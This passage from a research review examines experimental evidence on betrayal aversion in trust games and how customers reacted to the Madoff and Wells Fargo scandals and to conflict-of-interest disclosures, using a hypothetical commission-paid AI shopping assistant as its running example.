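A MAP measures how a person rates the whole gamble against the sure payment, not how much they mind each possible result, so something other than betrayal could produce the same gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider several other explanations. Trusters may dislike handing control to someone else, or having to judge a stranger's character and perhaps getting it wrong. They may also not want to put the other player in an awkward position, or to owe their winnings to another person's kindness.

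Control is the most serious of these. Suppose that giving up control to a person brings a fixed loss, whether or not the trustee turns out to be loyal. To explain the whole American gap, this loss would have to be 0.22, or $1.54. The same answers are consistent with a loss of $3.35 after a betrayal and with a loss of $1.54 every time a person trusts. An AI company would want to know which it is, because a user who fears betrayal might be won over by proof that an assistant takes no commissions, but a user who dislikes giving up control would hesitate to delegate even to a perfectly loyal assistant.

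In reply, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite the experiments in which employers pay to punish workers who shirk. Employers who merely disliked giving up control, or felt awkward about testing someone, would have no reason to spend money on revenge. Their spending makes it likely that betrayal costs exist, but it does not show that these costs account for the whole gap, because the same person can resent betrayal and dislike giving up control.

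The 2008 paper instead argues that research on control mostly concerns natural risks, so it does not establish that people feel less in control when they depend on a stranger than when they depend on an urn. Bohnet and colleagues think one could argue either way. This seems fair, since the decider can influence neither the stranger nor the urn, but it leaves the question open. They also reject the idea that trusters were reacting to social ambiguity (not knowing the odds of what another person will do), arguing that a MAP should not depend on those odds, but later researchers disputed this.

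### Small stakes between strangers

The participants in the six-country study were all university students, who earned the equivalent of about $13 on top of $10 for turning up. Bohnet and colleagues nonetheless suggest that political leaders would rather run a 1% risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8% risk of being killed by a subordinate. This is an illustration, and their experiments don't show how a betrayal cost changes with the stakes. A laptop buyer who loses $200 to a commission would suffer a further loss equivalent to about $96 if the betrayal cost stays at 48% of the difference between the good and bad outcomes, but only $3.35 if it is a fixed amount.

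The cost is also one that trusters anticipate. The researchers did not measure how bad the betrayed ones felt afterwards.

It is also unclear how much one anonymous stranger can betray another in a single round. The instructions avoided words like "trust" and called the trustee's choices option 1 and option 2. No trustee had promised anything, and 22 of the 31 Americans in that role chose the $22. Someone who loses by relying on such a person has less reason to feel betrayed than a subscriber whose assistant was supposed to be working for them. The experiments may therefore understate betrayal aversion among subscribers. But a subscriber can also compare prices now and then, and leave if the advice is bad. The students had no such protection, so people might be readier to trust an assistant than the students were to trust a stranger.

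## The dispute over what the number measures, 2009 to 2026

A truster who demands better odds from a person than from an urn may dread betrayal, but may also dislike giving up control or expect strangers to behave badly. To separate these motives, the economists Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser used a game in which the risk always came from people rather than an urn, and varied what trusters would find out afterwards.

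### Not knowing who did it

Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, describe a game between two strangers. The truster either accepts $5 for each of them or lets the trustee divide $30. The trustee then either splits the $30 evenly or keeps $28 and leaves the truster $2. Trusters make a single yes-or-no choice, so they don't have to state a minimum acceptable probability (MAP).

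In the basic version, trusters who took the risk received whatever their own partner had chosen, so anyone who got $2 knew that their partner had betrayed them. In this version, 65.4% of trusters took the risk. In another version, the experimenters paid each truster who took the risk according to a decision drawn at random from those of all the trustees in the session. A truster who got $2 knew that some trustee had been selfish, but not whether it was their own partner. The odds were the same, but 92.0% took the risk.

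Another version let trusters choose between their own partner, the random draw and the safe $5. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* reports that 46.2% chose the draw and nobody took the $5. Aimone and Houser (2012) report in *What you don't know won't hurt you* that investment fell by about one-third when trusters might learn that their partner had betrayed them.

This design removes several problems with comparing a person to an urn. Strangers' decisions set the odds in both versions, so a truster who thinks most strangers are selfish has the same reason to worry in each. The design also deals with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People often judge a loss against what they expected, so someone who expects more from a person than from an urn could be more upset at getting $8 from the person, even if they don't care about betrayal itself. When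 both payments come from the same pool of decisions, the expectations should be the same.

Two things change between the versions. Trusters no longer learn what their partner chose, and that choice no longer affects their pay. Aimone and Houser acknowledge that research had not yet separated a dislike of being betrayed from a dislike of knowing about it. The groups were also small. Half of the 228 participants were trustees, so the four treatments averaged fewer than 30 trusters each. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the 27-point difference is roughly 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 47 points.

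If the result holds, fear of betrayal might do little to keep users away from an assistant that is paid to steer them, until a leak or a news story makes them think they could find out about it. A laptop buyer who does not expect to find out about a commission is in much the same position as the trusters whose pay came from the pool.

### Trustees behave worse when nobody can find out

In these first three versions, 66.3% of trustees kept the $28. Trusting was still worth $6.38 on average, so trusters who took the safe $5 gave up money to avoid a possible betrayal.

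Trustees in those sessions did not know that some trusters would never learn what their partner had done. Aimone and Houser then ran a version in which everyone knew that trusters' pay would come from the pool. The share of trustees who kept the $28 rose to 85.3%, and the average return from trusting fell to $3.91. Trusters seem to have expected this, as only 58.8% took the risk. Aimone and Houser conclude that many trustees refrain from keeping the money because they do not want to make trusters feel betrayed, and that betrayal aversion helps groups as well as harming them.

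The change may have other causes. Trustees in the last version no longer decided what their own partners would earn, which may have eased their consciences regardless of anyone's feelings. Trusters and trustees also sat together and heard both sets of instructions, whereas previously they had sat in separate rooms with separate instructions. Still, nobody in any version could punish a selfish trustee, so secrecy appears to weaken a restraint that does not depend on punishment.

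### Unknown odds

Bohnet and her co-authors had ruled out social ambiguity as an explanation for their results because a MAP is a cutoff and should not depend on what someone believes the odds are. In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (2020), Li, Turmunkh and Wakker reply that this describes a perfectly consistent decision-maker, and that most people are not perfectly consistent.

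The cutoff argument requires people to consider each possible value of the hidden number separately, as if the experimenters had already opened the envelope. But participants write down a MAP before learning the number. Li and colleagues think participants more naturally consider their overall chances of ending up with $15, $10 or $8 if they write a particular MAP. If so, beliefs affect the MAP chosen by someone who dislikes unknown odds.

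Their worked example uses Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs. The truster values the $15 at 1, the sure $10 at 0.245 and the $8 at 0, and has no betrayal aversion. She thinks there is a 50% chance that 29% of trustees are trustworthy, and otherwise treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If she states a MAP of 0.25, she has a 38% chance of getting $15, a 12% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $8.

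Li and colleagues model a strong dislike of unknown odds by squaring the chance of getting each outcome or something better. The package is then worth

0.38² + (0.504² − 0.38²) × 0.245 ≈ 0.17

If she writes 0.73 instead, she will probably get the sure $10, and her chance of ending up with $8 falls to about 2%. This is worth about 0.25 to her, so she writes 0.73. With the urn she has no such pessimistic information, so she treats every percentage as equally likely, and her best answer is 0.39. Her two answers differ by 0.34 even though she is not averse to betrayal.

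| Attitude to unknown odds | Best MAP, trust game | Best MAP, urn |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strong dislike | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Pattern typical of how people weigh known risks | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Preference for unknown odds | 0.23 | 0.22 |

This shows that a gap in MAPs does not prove betrayal aversion, though it doesn't establish that ambiguity caused the gap in the original experiments. The example depends on the assumption that trusters are more pessimistic about people than about urns, which seems plausible. With the typical pattern in the third row, the gap is 0.09, less than half of the 0.22 that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found.

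### Cards, snacks and strangers

Li and colleagues then measured attitudes to unknown odds directly, with 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student faced three possible events, A, B and C. For one group, the event depended on a card from a deck of unknown composition. For another, it depended on which snack an anonymous partner would pick. For the last group, it depended on the partner's choice in a trust game, which could be generous, selfish or in between. The snack group is the important control because its members faced uncertainty about a person but could not be betrayed.

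Through a series of choices, the researchers found what known chance of winning €15 a student considered as good as a bet on each letter and each pair of letters. If someone treats unknown odds like known ones, their average for single letters and their average for pairs should add up to 1. In the card group, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.60. The shortfall of 0.07 is an index of how much people dislike the ambiguity.

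The index was 0.07 for cards, 0.01 for snacks and −0.05 in the trust game. Only the figure for cards differed significantly from zero. Students therefore disliked unknown odds about a deck of cards but not about another student, even one with a reason to be selfish. Li and colleagues suggest that people feel more competent to judge a fellow student than a marked deck.

This is evidence against the idea that people especially dread uncertainty about other people, but it makes the original gap harder to explain. If people mind unknown odds less when they come from a person, they should demand better odds from the urn than from a person, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser found the opposite. To explain the gap, Li and colleagues still have to assume that people are pessimistic about strangers, as in their worked example.

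The index also probably could not detect a betrayal cost. The students made side bets on what a partner would do, and a bet on the selfish choice paid out when the partner was selfish. A person who hates being cheated could still bet calmly on whether someone is a cheat. Because the index averages bets for and against each choice, any distress at a selfish partner would tend to cancel out. Li and colleagues say they do not make strong empirical claims.

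Their theory cannot easily explain Aimone and Houser's result. Those trusters never stated a MAP, so they had no package of cutoffs to misjudge. In both versions, they did not know the odds, which depended on the same trustees. Dislike of unknown odds and pessimism about strangers should therefore have lowered trust equally in the two versions, yet trust differed by 27 points.

Li and colleagues also found that students distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events, which means treating poor odds as better than they are and good odds as worse. Because this tendency was stronger in the trust game, students would tend to prefer a stranger to a lottery when the chance of a good outcome is low, and the lottery when it is high.

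### Too polite to distrust

An experiment at Cornell had already found something like the first half of this pattern. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) collected decisions from 77 trustees and sorted most of them into two groups, one in which 80% had returned money and one in which 46% had. They then told trusters their true chance of meeting a trustworthy partner. Each truster decided whether to risk $5 for a chance of $10, once on the partner and once on an urn with the same odds.

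When the chance of winning was 80%, 77.5% of participants bet on the urn, but only 28.6% did when it was 46%. At 46%, significantly more were willing to trust a person than to bet on the urn. The odds affected decisions about the urn much more than decisions about people.

Generosity could explain some of this. A truster who kept the $5 left the trustee with nothing, whereas nobody else stood to gain from the urn. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) used extended lottery games, in which a second person can also win. They ran two studies with 841 participants, varied the payoffs, and matched the games on how likely participants thought they were to win. They found no betrayal aversion in either study. Participants were more willing to risk money on a stranger than on a lottery.

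Fetchenhauer and his co-authors call this principled trustfulness. They think people trust strangers because they feel they ought to, and because refusing would insult the other person. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer compare a trust game with a game that has the same payoffs but is modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the partner responds to the truster's decision. In the other game, both players move at once, so neither openly trusts or refuses to trust the other. In two studies, 63% and 56% of students took the risk in the trust game, compared with 31% and 36% in the other. Students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but this explained only part of the difference.

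Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that the conflict with the MAP experiments arises because people who state a MAP are setting the terms on which they would enter a relationship, and can demand a lot without offending anyone. People find it harder to refuse when they have to say yes or no to a particular person.

This can't be the full explanation, because Aimone and Houser also asked for a yes or no and found that the prospect of discovering a betrayal reduced trust. But the findings are compatible. In Aimone and Houser's game, the truster had a partner in both versions, and that partner could get the $28 or $15 whether the truster's own pay came from the partner or from the pool. Politeness should therefore have affected both versions about equally. When Fetchenhauer and colleagues compared a stranger with a lottery, politeness made people more willing to choose the stranger, while any fear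 of betrayal made them less willing. Their result shows that politeness had the larger effect, and the fear may have been small or absent.

A shopper deciding whether to use an assistant faces the second kind of choice, which is whether to rely on someone at all. If much of people's trust in strangers comes from courtesy, they may not extend the same courtesy to software, though only experiments with machine trustees can settle that.

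### Two experiments in Maastricht

Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, tried to combine the MAP with Aimone and Houser's control over the odds. First-year students at Maastricht University stated MAPs either for a trust game or for a version in which a computer made the second move. Polipciuc told the second group that the computer would draw from a set of decisions identical to the real trustees' decisions, so both groups had the same grounds for optimism or pessimism.

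Polipciuc mainly wanted to see whether students minded betrayal more when it came from outside their own group. The university had randomly assigned them to groups of about 60 who took classes together. Polipciuc ran one experiment about a month after the groups formed and another seven months later, and betrayal aversion did not depend on the partner's group in either.

Unexpectedly, betrayal aversion appeared only in the first experiment. The average MAP there was 61 percent with a trustee and 53 percent with the computer, a difference that narrowly missed conventional statistical significance in the simplest test. In the second experiment, the average was 58 percent with a trustee and 62 percent with the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

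Students in the second experiment finished faster than those in the first, with a median of 10.7 minutes against 13.6. This counts against Polipciuc's suggestion that they may have thought harder because they were allowed 40 minutes rather than 20. Another suggestion is that the later sample may have been more analytical because weaker students had dropped out. But results in the trust game barely changed. The gap disappeared mainly because students demanded better odds from the computer, and it is not clear why more analytical students would do that.

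I would be wary of building much on either experiment's result, were it not that so few others control the odds this well.

The first used only 65 of its 173 trusters and computer-game players, because most of the others had misunderstood the instructions. With everyone included, the gap was not significant. The stakes were also low, since students earned tickets that gave them about a 2% or 3% chance of winning a €100 voucher.

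Polipciuc reviews earlier work and finds that most studies show little or no betrayal aversion when they equalise the odds and tell participants so. Two exceptions are Aimone and Houser's study and one by Polipciuc and Strobel whose data overlap with those of the first Maastricht experiment. Engelmann and others found an effect only when trusters believed people were more trustworthy than they actually were.

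The review also covers evidence that motives matter when betrayal aversion does appear. Butler and Miller found in 2018 that it disappeared or reversed when trustees did not know how their choices would affect the truster. Polipciuc and Strobel found no betrayal aversion when both players wanted the same outcome, so that a bad result was little evidence of the trustee's motives. Both findings fit the distinction between an honest mistake and paid steering. They suggest that betrayal-averse people are wary of being exploited, not of depending on others in general.

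### Averages hide opposite preferences

The 56 participants in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* were also told that the odds were the same in both games. The average MAP was 53.5% with a trustee and 49.4% with a lottery, a gap of 4.1 points. But the 45% who were averse to betrayal required odds 24 points better from a person than from a lottery, while the 32% who preferred a person accepted odds about 21 points worse. With preferences this varied, a sample of 56 is too small to distinguish an average gap of 4 points from zero.

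Some of this spread must be noise, because even if everyone were indifferent, slightly careless answers would make about as many people look averse to betrayal as attracted to it. However, in a follow-up with 71 people, those who were more averse to betrayal when they stood to gain money were also more averse when they stood to lose it, so the task seems to measure a real difference between people. That difference was not significantly related to how cautious they were with ordinary gambles, so a company could not identify its most betrayal-averse users by looking for those who avoid risk.

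Brain imaging offers some support for an emotional explanation, in which people avoid trusting in order to avoid a bad feeling. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, cite a 2014 study by Aimone, Houser and Weber as further evidence of betrayal aversion. The study found more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions, when participants played with a human than with a computer. But the insula is active in many mental states, so the scans cannot show that participants feared betrayal.

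### A betrayal term in a model

Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, tried to separate the pain of betrayal from the pain of losing money. They gave 49 university students in China 200 gambles and 200 offers to cooperate with a partner. Each time, the student could keep a sum of up to ¥1 or risk it, with a known chance of success between 10% and 90%. Success doubled the money and failure cost half of it. In the cooperation task, the partner also benefited from a success and took the lost half after a failure.

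Students' odds of accepting the risk with a partner were less than half their odds of accepting the gambles, although the chances and their own payoffs were the same. The difference grew with the sum at risk, which is some evidence that aversion to betrayal rises with the stakes, at least for very small sums.

The preferred model values the risky option as

w(p) × V(gain) + w(1 − p) × [V(loss) − κ] + value placed on the partner's earnings

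Here p is the chance of success, w allows for people misjudging probabilities, and V allows losses to weigh more than gains. The term κ is the loss of utility from betrayal, on top of the lost money, and plays much the same role as b in Bohnet and colleagues' formula. Tang and colleagues then tested how well the betrayal and loss terms predicted students' choices. They estimated 6.96 for betrayal and 2.22 for loss, and concluded that betrayal discourages cooperation more. But they had derived both terms from those same choices, so the comparison mostly describes how the model divides the students' reluctance between the two terms.

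They also recorded the brain's electrical activity. The betrayal term was related to activity from about 400 milliseconds after the sum appeared, and the loss term only from about 600 milliseconds. One reviewer suspected that the two time windows captured a single response.

The reviews published with *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* raised more serious problems with the model. One reviewer noted that κ seems to be zero for about half of the participants, and that the preferred model fits only slightly better than its rivals. Another pointed out that κ could reflect envy of the partner's gains as well as betrayal. The partners were also fictitious, and six students doubted that they were real. In response, the researchers promised to simplify the model, moderate their claims and describe κ more cautiously, as an aversion to a partner's expected defection.

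Half of the participants had a κ of zero, which is a problem for the claim that betrayal generally matters more than money but agrees rather well with the individual measurements. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, 55% of people were indifferent to betrayal or preferred to rely on a person. Tang and colleagues' model does not allow κ to be negative, so anyone who preferred a person would probably get a κ of zero.

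### How much is left

The table compares the gap in MAPs across experiments. In the original design, participants did not know that the odds were the same with a person and with the urn.

| Experiment | Did participants know the odds matched? | Gap in MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | No | 0.22 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, six countries | No | 0.15 |
| Hong and Bohnet | No | 0.07 |
| *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* | Yes | 0.04 |
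| Polipciuc, first experiment | Yes | 0.08 |
| Polipciuc, second experiment | Yes | −0.04 |

The last three gaps, weighted by the number of participants, average about 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few people. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from participants believing different things about people than about urns. The best remaining evidence for betrayal aversion is Aimone and Houser's experiment, where beliefs should not have differed and the effect was large. It is worth replicating with several hundred trusters.

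The dispute is only about reluctance to trust. People in the punishment experiments already knew what had happened to them, so unknown odds cannot explain why they spent money to hurt someone who had taken from them on purpose.

If the loss from betrayal rises in proportion to the stakes, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's figures implied that the laptop buyer who loses $200 to a commission also loses satisfaction worth about $96. A gap of 0.02 would imply about $10. For the 45% of people in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* who were averse to betrayal, the same formula gives about $140. That is probably too high, because selecting people by their answers also selects for errors that overstate their aversion. Still, a vendor that plans for the average user could badly misjudge these people.

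## What clients did when human advisers and firms were caught, 2005 onwards

The players in these experiments had no history together and little money at stake, but Bernard Madoff's clients had trusted him with their savings, often for years. Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. When it collapsed in December 2008, clients lost between $10 billion and $17 billion.

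### Investors who left honest advisers

*Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) studied how Madoff's fraud affected the advisers of people who were not his clients. It focused on these people because Madoff's own clients might have withdrawn money from other advisers simply because they were now poorer. The study also dropped every adviser that had allegedly invested with Madoff, which left 3,951 American firms with no known part in the fraud.

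The bankruptcy court had published a list of Madoff's clients, with 10,276 different names and their addresses. The researchers used it to measure each adviser's exposure in two ways. One measure counted victims in the ZIP codes where the adviser had offices, and the other counted victims per 1,000 people in the states where the adviser had clients. They then compared how the assets of more and less exposed advisers changed between 2006–2007 and 2009–2010.

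Advisers that averaged at least one victim per office ZIP code ended up managing about 6.7% less money than comparable advisers elsewhere. On the second measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the money an adviser managed by 4.9%. Across all the firms, the loss comes to about $363 billion, or roughly 5% of the money they managed. The victims' own losses could explain less than a twentieth of that. The total is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $80 billion to $640 billion.

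Some of the money that clients withdrew from advisers went into banks. Deposits grew about 4% more in ZIP codes with a Madoff victim than in those without, which amounts to about $97 billion, or 27% of the withdrawals. Gurun and colleagues could not follow individual investors from adviser to bank, so the 27% comes from comparing two separate estimates. They don't know where the rest of the money went.

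Deposits rose by over 5% in victims' own ZIP codes and by almost 3% within ten miles, but showed no unusual growth farther away. Withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations. Madoff had found many of his clients through the Jewish community. The researchers infer that distrust spread mainly between people who knew each other, because news coverage would have reached a wider area.

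Exposed advisers lost an unusually large share of their assets in 2009 and had not regained it by 2012, even though the stock market had recovered.

The fraud came to light during a financial crisis, when wealthy, older investors might have moved to safety anyway. But the results held when the researchers compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious composition. The exposed areas also showed no such withdrawals in any other year from 2002 onwards, though this check is weaker because none of those years had a panic like that of 2008.

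Gurun and colleagues measured a loss of trust that spread from one dishonest adviser to thousands of others and lasted for years. These investors cannot have been punishing a betrayer, because the advisers they left had done nothing to them. Gurun and colleagues acknowledge that investors may simply have decided that theft was more likely than they had thought, which would explain their behaviour without betrayal aversion.

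Advisers who also offered financial planning, which involves regular personal contact, lost hardly any money because of the fraud. Advisers who had custody of their clients' cash and securities, which makes stealing much easier, did not lose significantly more than those who didn't. Clients seem to have relied on their relationship with the adviser instead of the protection of having someone else hold their assets, perhaps because few of them understood that safeguard.

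### A bank that opened accounts in its customers' names

Madoff stole from his clients, which is worse than steering them towards a profitable product. The scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank, is closer to paid steering. Its employees opened about two million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' knowledge, and federal regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. *Wells Fargo's Scandal Could End Up Costing Bank $8 Billion* (Shen, 2016) reported a consulting firm's forecast that the bank could lose up to $212 billion in deposits over the next year and a half.

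Wells Fargo's customers were unhappy, but account closures did not rise much. Wells Fargo (2016) reported that in October, the first full month after the settlement, its customer loyalty score was 52.3%, down from 61.2% a year earlier. New checking accounts were down 44% and credit card applications 50%. But customers closed only 3% more checking accounts than a year earlier, and average deposits were up 8%. In February 2017, new accounts were still down 43%, while closures were down 11% from a year earlier and deposits were up 6% (Wells Fargo, 2017).

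The drop in new accounts probably overstates how many people avoided the bank, because Wells Fargo had cut its marketing and some of the accounts in the earlier figures may have been fake. The figures for closures and deposits do not have this problem, and they show no sign of the exodus that the consultants thought possible.

In *Trust as an Entry Barrier*, Yang (2021) compared American counties by the share of bank deposits that Wells Fargo held before the scandal. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, the average probability that a borrower chose an online mortgage company rose by 2% after the scandal, and people became about 10% less likely to say they trusted banks. Other banks lost borrowers too. There was no such change in counties where JPMorgan Chase had a large share, so a general retreat from big banks is an unlikely explanation.

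The 2% is small, and Yang's exposure measure cannot show which borrowers knew or cared about the scandal. Still, in both the Madoff and Wells Fargo studies, the betrayal also hurt competitors who had not committed it. An honest AI vendor could therefore lose users when a rival's assistant turns out to take commissions.

### Betrayed customers and dissatisfied ones

Bank statistics can show which customers left, but not why they left or what those who stayed wanted to do to the bank. Marketing researchers have asked customers directly, and they distinguish dissatisfaction, the feeling that a service fell short, from perceived betrayal, the belief that the company broke the rules of its relationship with the customer.

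In *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher (2007) asked why loyal customers sometimes try to punish a company when they have nothing material to gain. They studied customers who had experienced a service failure followed by a poor attempt to put it right. Perceived betrayal was a key force behind these customers' efforts to restore fairness, including retaliation, and a good relationship with the company could make the reaction worse. Grégoire and Fisher call this effect "love becomes hate". When they replaced betrayal with anger or dissatisfaction in their model, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. But the result for anger was fairly close to the threshold, so the study separates betrayal from dissatisfaction more convincingly than from anger.

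In this research, a customer's sense of betrayal can begin with an honest mistake. The Academy of Marketing Science's *How to Reduce Customer Anger After a Service Failure* describes customers who would have tolerated a late flight or a billing error but take it personally when the company dismisses their complaint. The laptop buyer whose assistant misread a model number might also feel betrayed if the vendor refused to discuss the error.

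For *When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate* (2009), Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux repeatedly surveyed people who had complained about a company online. Over time, the customers' desire for revenge faded, while their desire to avoid the company grew. Among those who had had a strong relationship with the company, the desire for revenge faded more slowly and the desire for avoidance grew faster. These customers were also more receptive to an apology and compensation.

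People who complain publicly are probably angrier than most. Loyal customers might need a much worse experience before they complain publicly, in which case their lasting resentment would partly reflect how badly the company had treated them. The survey also measured what customers wanted to do, and many people who want to avoid a company keep using it.

Losing trust in a company and wanting to hurt it appear to be separate reactions. In *Causes and consequences of grudge‐holding in service relationships*, participants read about bad service and said how they would respond. Those who held a grudge wanted to retaliate and avoided communicating with the company. Once the researchers took grudges into account, loss of trust did not explain either response. However, the participants were responding to imagined grievances.

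### When loyalty softens the blow

In an earlier paper, *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher (2006) proposed that the effect of a strong relationship on the desire to retaliate depends on how much control customers think the company had over the failure. If customers think the company could hardly have prevented it, the researchers expected loyal customers to want to retaliate less than others do, which they call "love is blind". If customers think the company could have prevented it, they expected loyal customers to want to retaliate more.

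*Double jeopardy*, a study of people who complained online, found that customers who had a strong relationship with the company were at first more forgiving than those with a weak one, but more vengeful after several further failures. A conciliatory reply from the company helped when there had been few or no further failures, but after several it increased loyal customers' desire for revenge.

Paid steering looks bad on both counts. A vendor can choose not to take commissions, and a buyer who discovers one will suspect that there were others. It is less clear whether the buyer would react as they would to a single failure or to a long series, because customers in *Double jeopardy* experienced each failure as it happened, while the buyer would learn of all of them at once.

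The financial planners in the Madoff study also kept their clients, but they were innocent. Their experience suggests that a good relationship can protect a company from suspicion that someone else caused. It is weak evidence of how clients would have treated a planner who had stolen from them.

### Telling clients about the conflict

Many advisers have something to gain from their advice, so regulators often require them to disclose that interest. For example, a doctor who owns a share in a clinic may have to tell patients so when referring them there. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

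Disclosure is meant to put clients on guard. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about sellers' motives, their usual tactics and ways to resist them. A shopper who knows that a salesperson earns commission can discount the praise for the expensive model. But the shopper has to work out by how much, and the salesperson may also respond to the disclosure.

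*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found problems with both advisers and clients. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as clients and estimated the value of the coins in six jars, earning more for accurate estimates. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and gave each client a suggested value.

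Clients estimated how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one version, a note under the advice told clients that the adviser would profit from a high estimate.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
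|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Clients trusted the advice somewhat less, and their estimates were about $2.50 further from it than without disclosure, but this was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Clients made larger errors and probably earned less, although that difference was just short of statistical significance.

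Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have expected clients to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

Most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice could bring a client closer to the true value, and the average estimate with disclosure was only two cents off. Cain therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of real houses, and each client kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Clients now discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first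 experiment.

Even a blunt warning may do little. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a suggested figure for the population of the United States, either 50% too high or 50% too low, and asked similar questions on other topics. They warned some students that the suggestions came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. People can use persuasion knowledge to recognize that a number is biased and still not know the right number.

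### Following advice they distrust

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger who chose between two lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a preliminary test preferred it. But some advisers would win a prize only if the stranger chose B. The stranger could see all the prizes and made the choice in front of the adviser.

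When advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of the strangers chose B. When advisers had to disclose it in writing, 76% did. With larger prizes, the share choosing B rose from 30% to 75%. Strangers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at refusing, because the disclosure had effectively become a request for a favour.

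In a third experiment, everyone learned of the conflict, either from the adviser or from a private note in their instructions. Of those told by the adviser, 75% chose B, compared with 53% of those who read the note. Trust was about the same in both groups, so the note seems to have helped by easing the social pressure. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced that pressure.

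This resembles the courtesy that Fetchenhauer and Dunning think makes people trust strangers. It may matter much less with an AI assistant, which does not stand beside the buyer hoping for a prize. A label on a sponsored recommendation might then work more like the private note, but the buyer would still have to decide how far to discount the advice.

Some experiments find that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real clients usually face an adviser who might be biased, and who may sincerely believe the advice. Robertson finds that disclosure improves laypeople's decisions when they can also consult an unbiased adviser. This seems plausible, because a warning is much more useful to someone who can get the right answer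 elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop through an AI assistant can compare prices on other sites, but may have chosen the assistant to avoid doing so.

### Angry customers who stay

Few of Wells Fargo's customers left, although their loyalty scores had fallen sharply. One likely reason is switching costs, the money, time and effort it takes to change banks. Someone leaving a bank has to open a new account, redirect their wages and update every automatic payment. A person choosing a first bank has to do most of this anyway, so avoiding Wells Fargo takes almost no extra effort.

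Going by the bank's rounded totals, it opened about 260,000 fewer checking accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier, while customers closed only about 6,000 more. Even if fewer fake accounts and reduced marketing explain most of the drop, the number of new customers who avoided the bank could easily have exceeded the number of existing customers who left. Yang's mortgage results fit this explanation, because borrowers choose a lender afresh when they take out a new mortgage.

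Deposit insurance also made staying fairly safe. Yang credits it for the scandal's minimal effect on deposits, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management. Customers who thought the bank dishonest could still expect to get their money back. Clients of investment advisers had no such protection against another Madoff, but they could move their savings to an insured bank. This may be why people who had lost nothing to Madoff withdrew billions from honest advisers, while customers of a bank that had cheated people mostly stayed.

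Customers also need a better alternative before they leave. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How the Wells Fargo Scandal Will Reverberate*, Conti-Brown calls moving one's money reasonable and mentions online banks as an option, but notes that an older generation values relationships with a bank. Customers who had concluded that all banks were dishonest had even less reason to move.

If the desire to avoid a company grows over time, as it did among the online complainants, more customers might have left later. Closures in February 2017 were below the previous year's level, but five months may be too short to see this effect.

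Wells Fargo's managers did not expect the loss of new customers to hurt the bank much either. The finance chief estimated that a full quarter of lower credit card applications would reduce the following year's revenue by at most $25 million, Banker & Tradesman reports. Analysts expected revenue of more than $91 billion that year, and the regulators' fine was more than seven times the estimated loss.

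## Whether people feel betrayed by algorithms and AI, 2003 to 2026

Madoff's clients and Wells Fargo's customers knew that people had cheated them, but users of an AI assistant deal with software. If the assistant's maker is paid to steer their choices, users might react as they would to a dishonest adviser, or as the players in Zurich reacted to dice.

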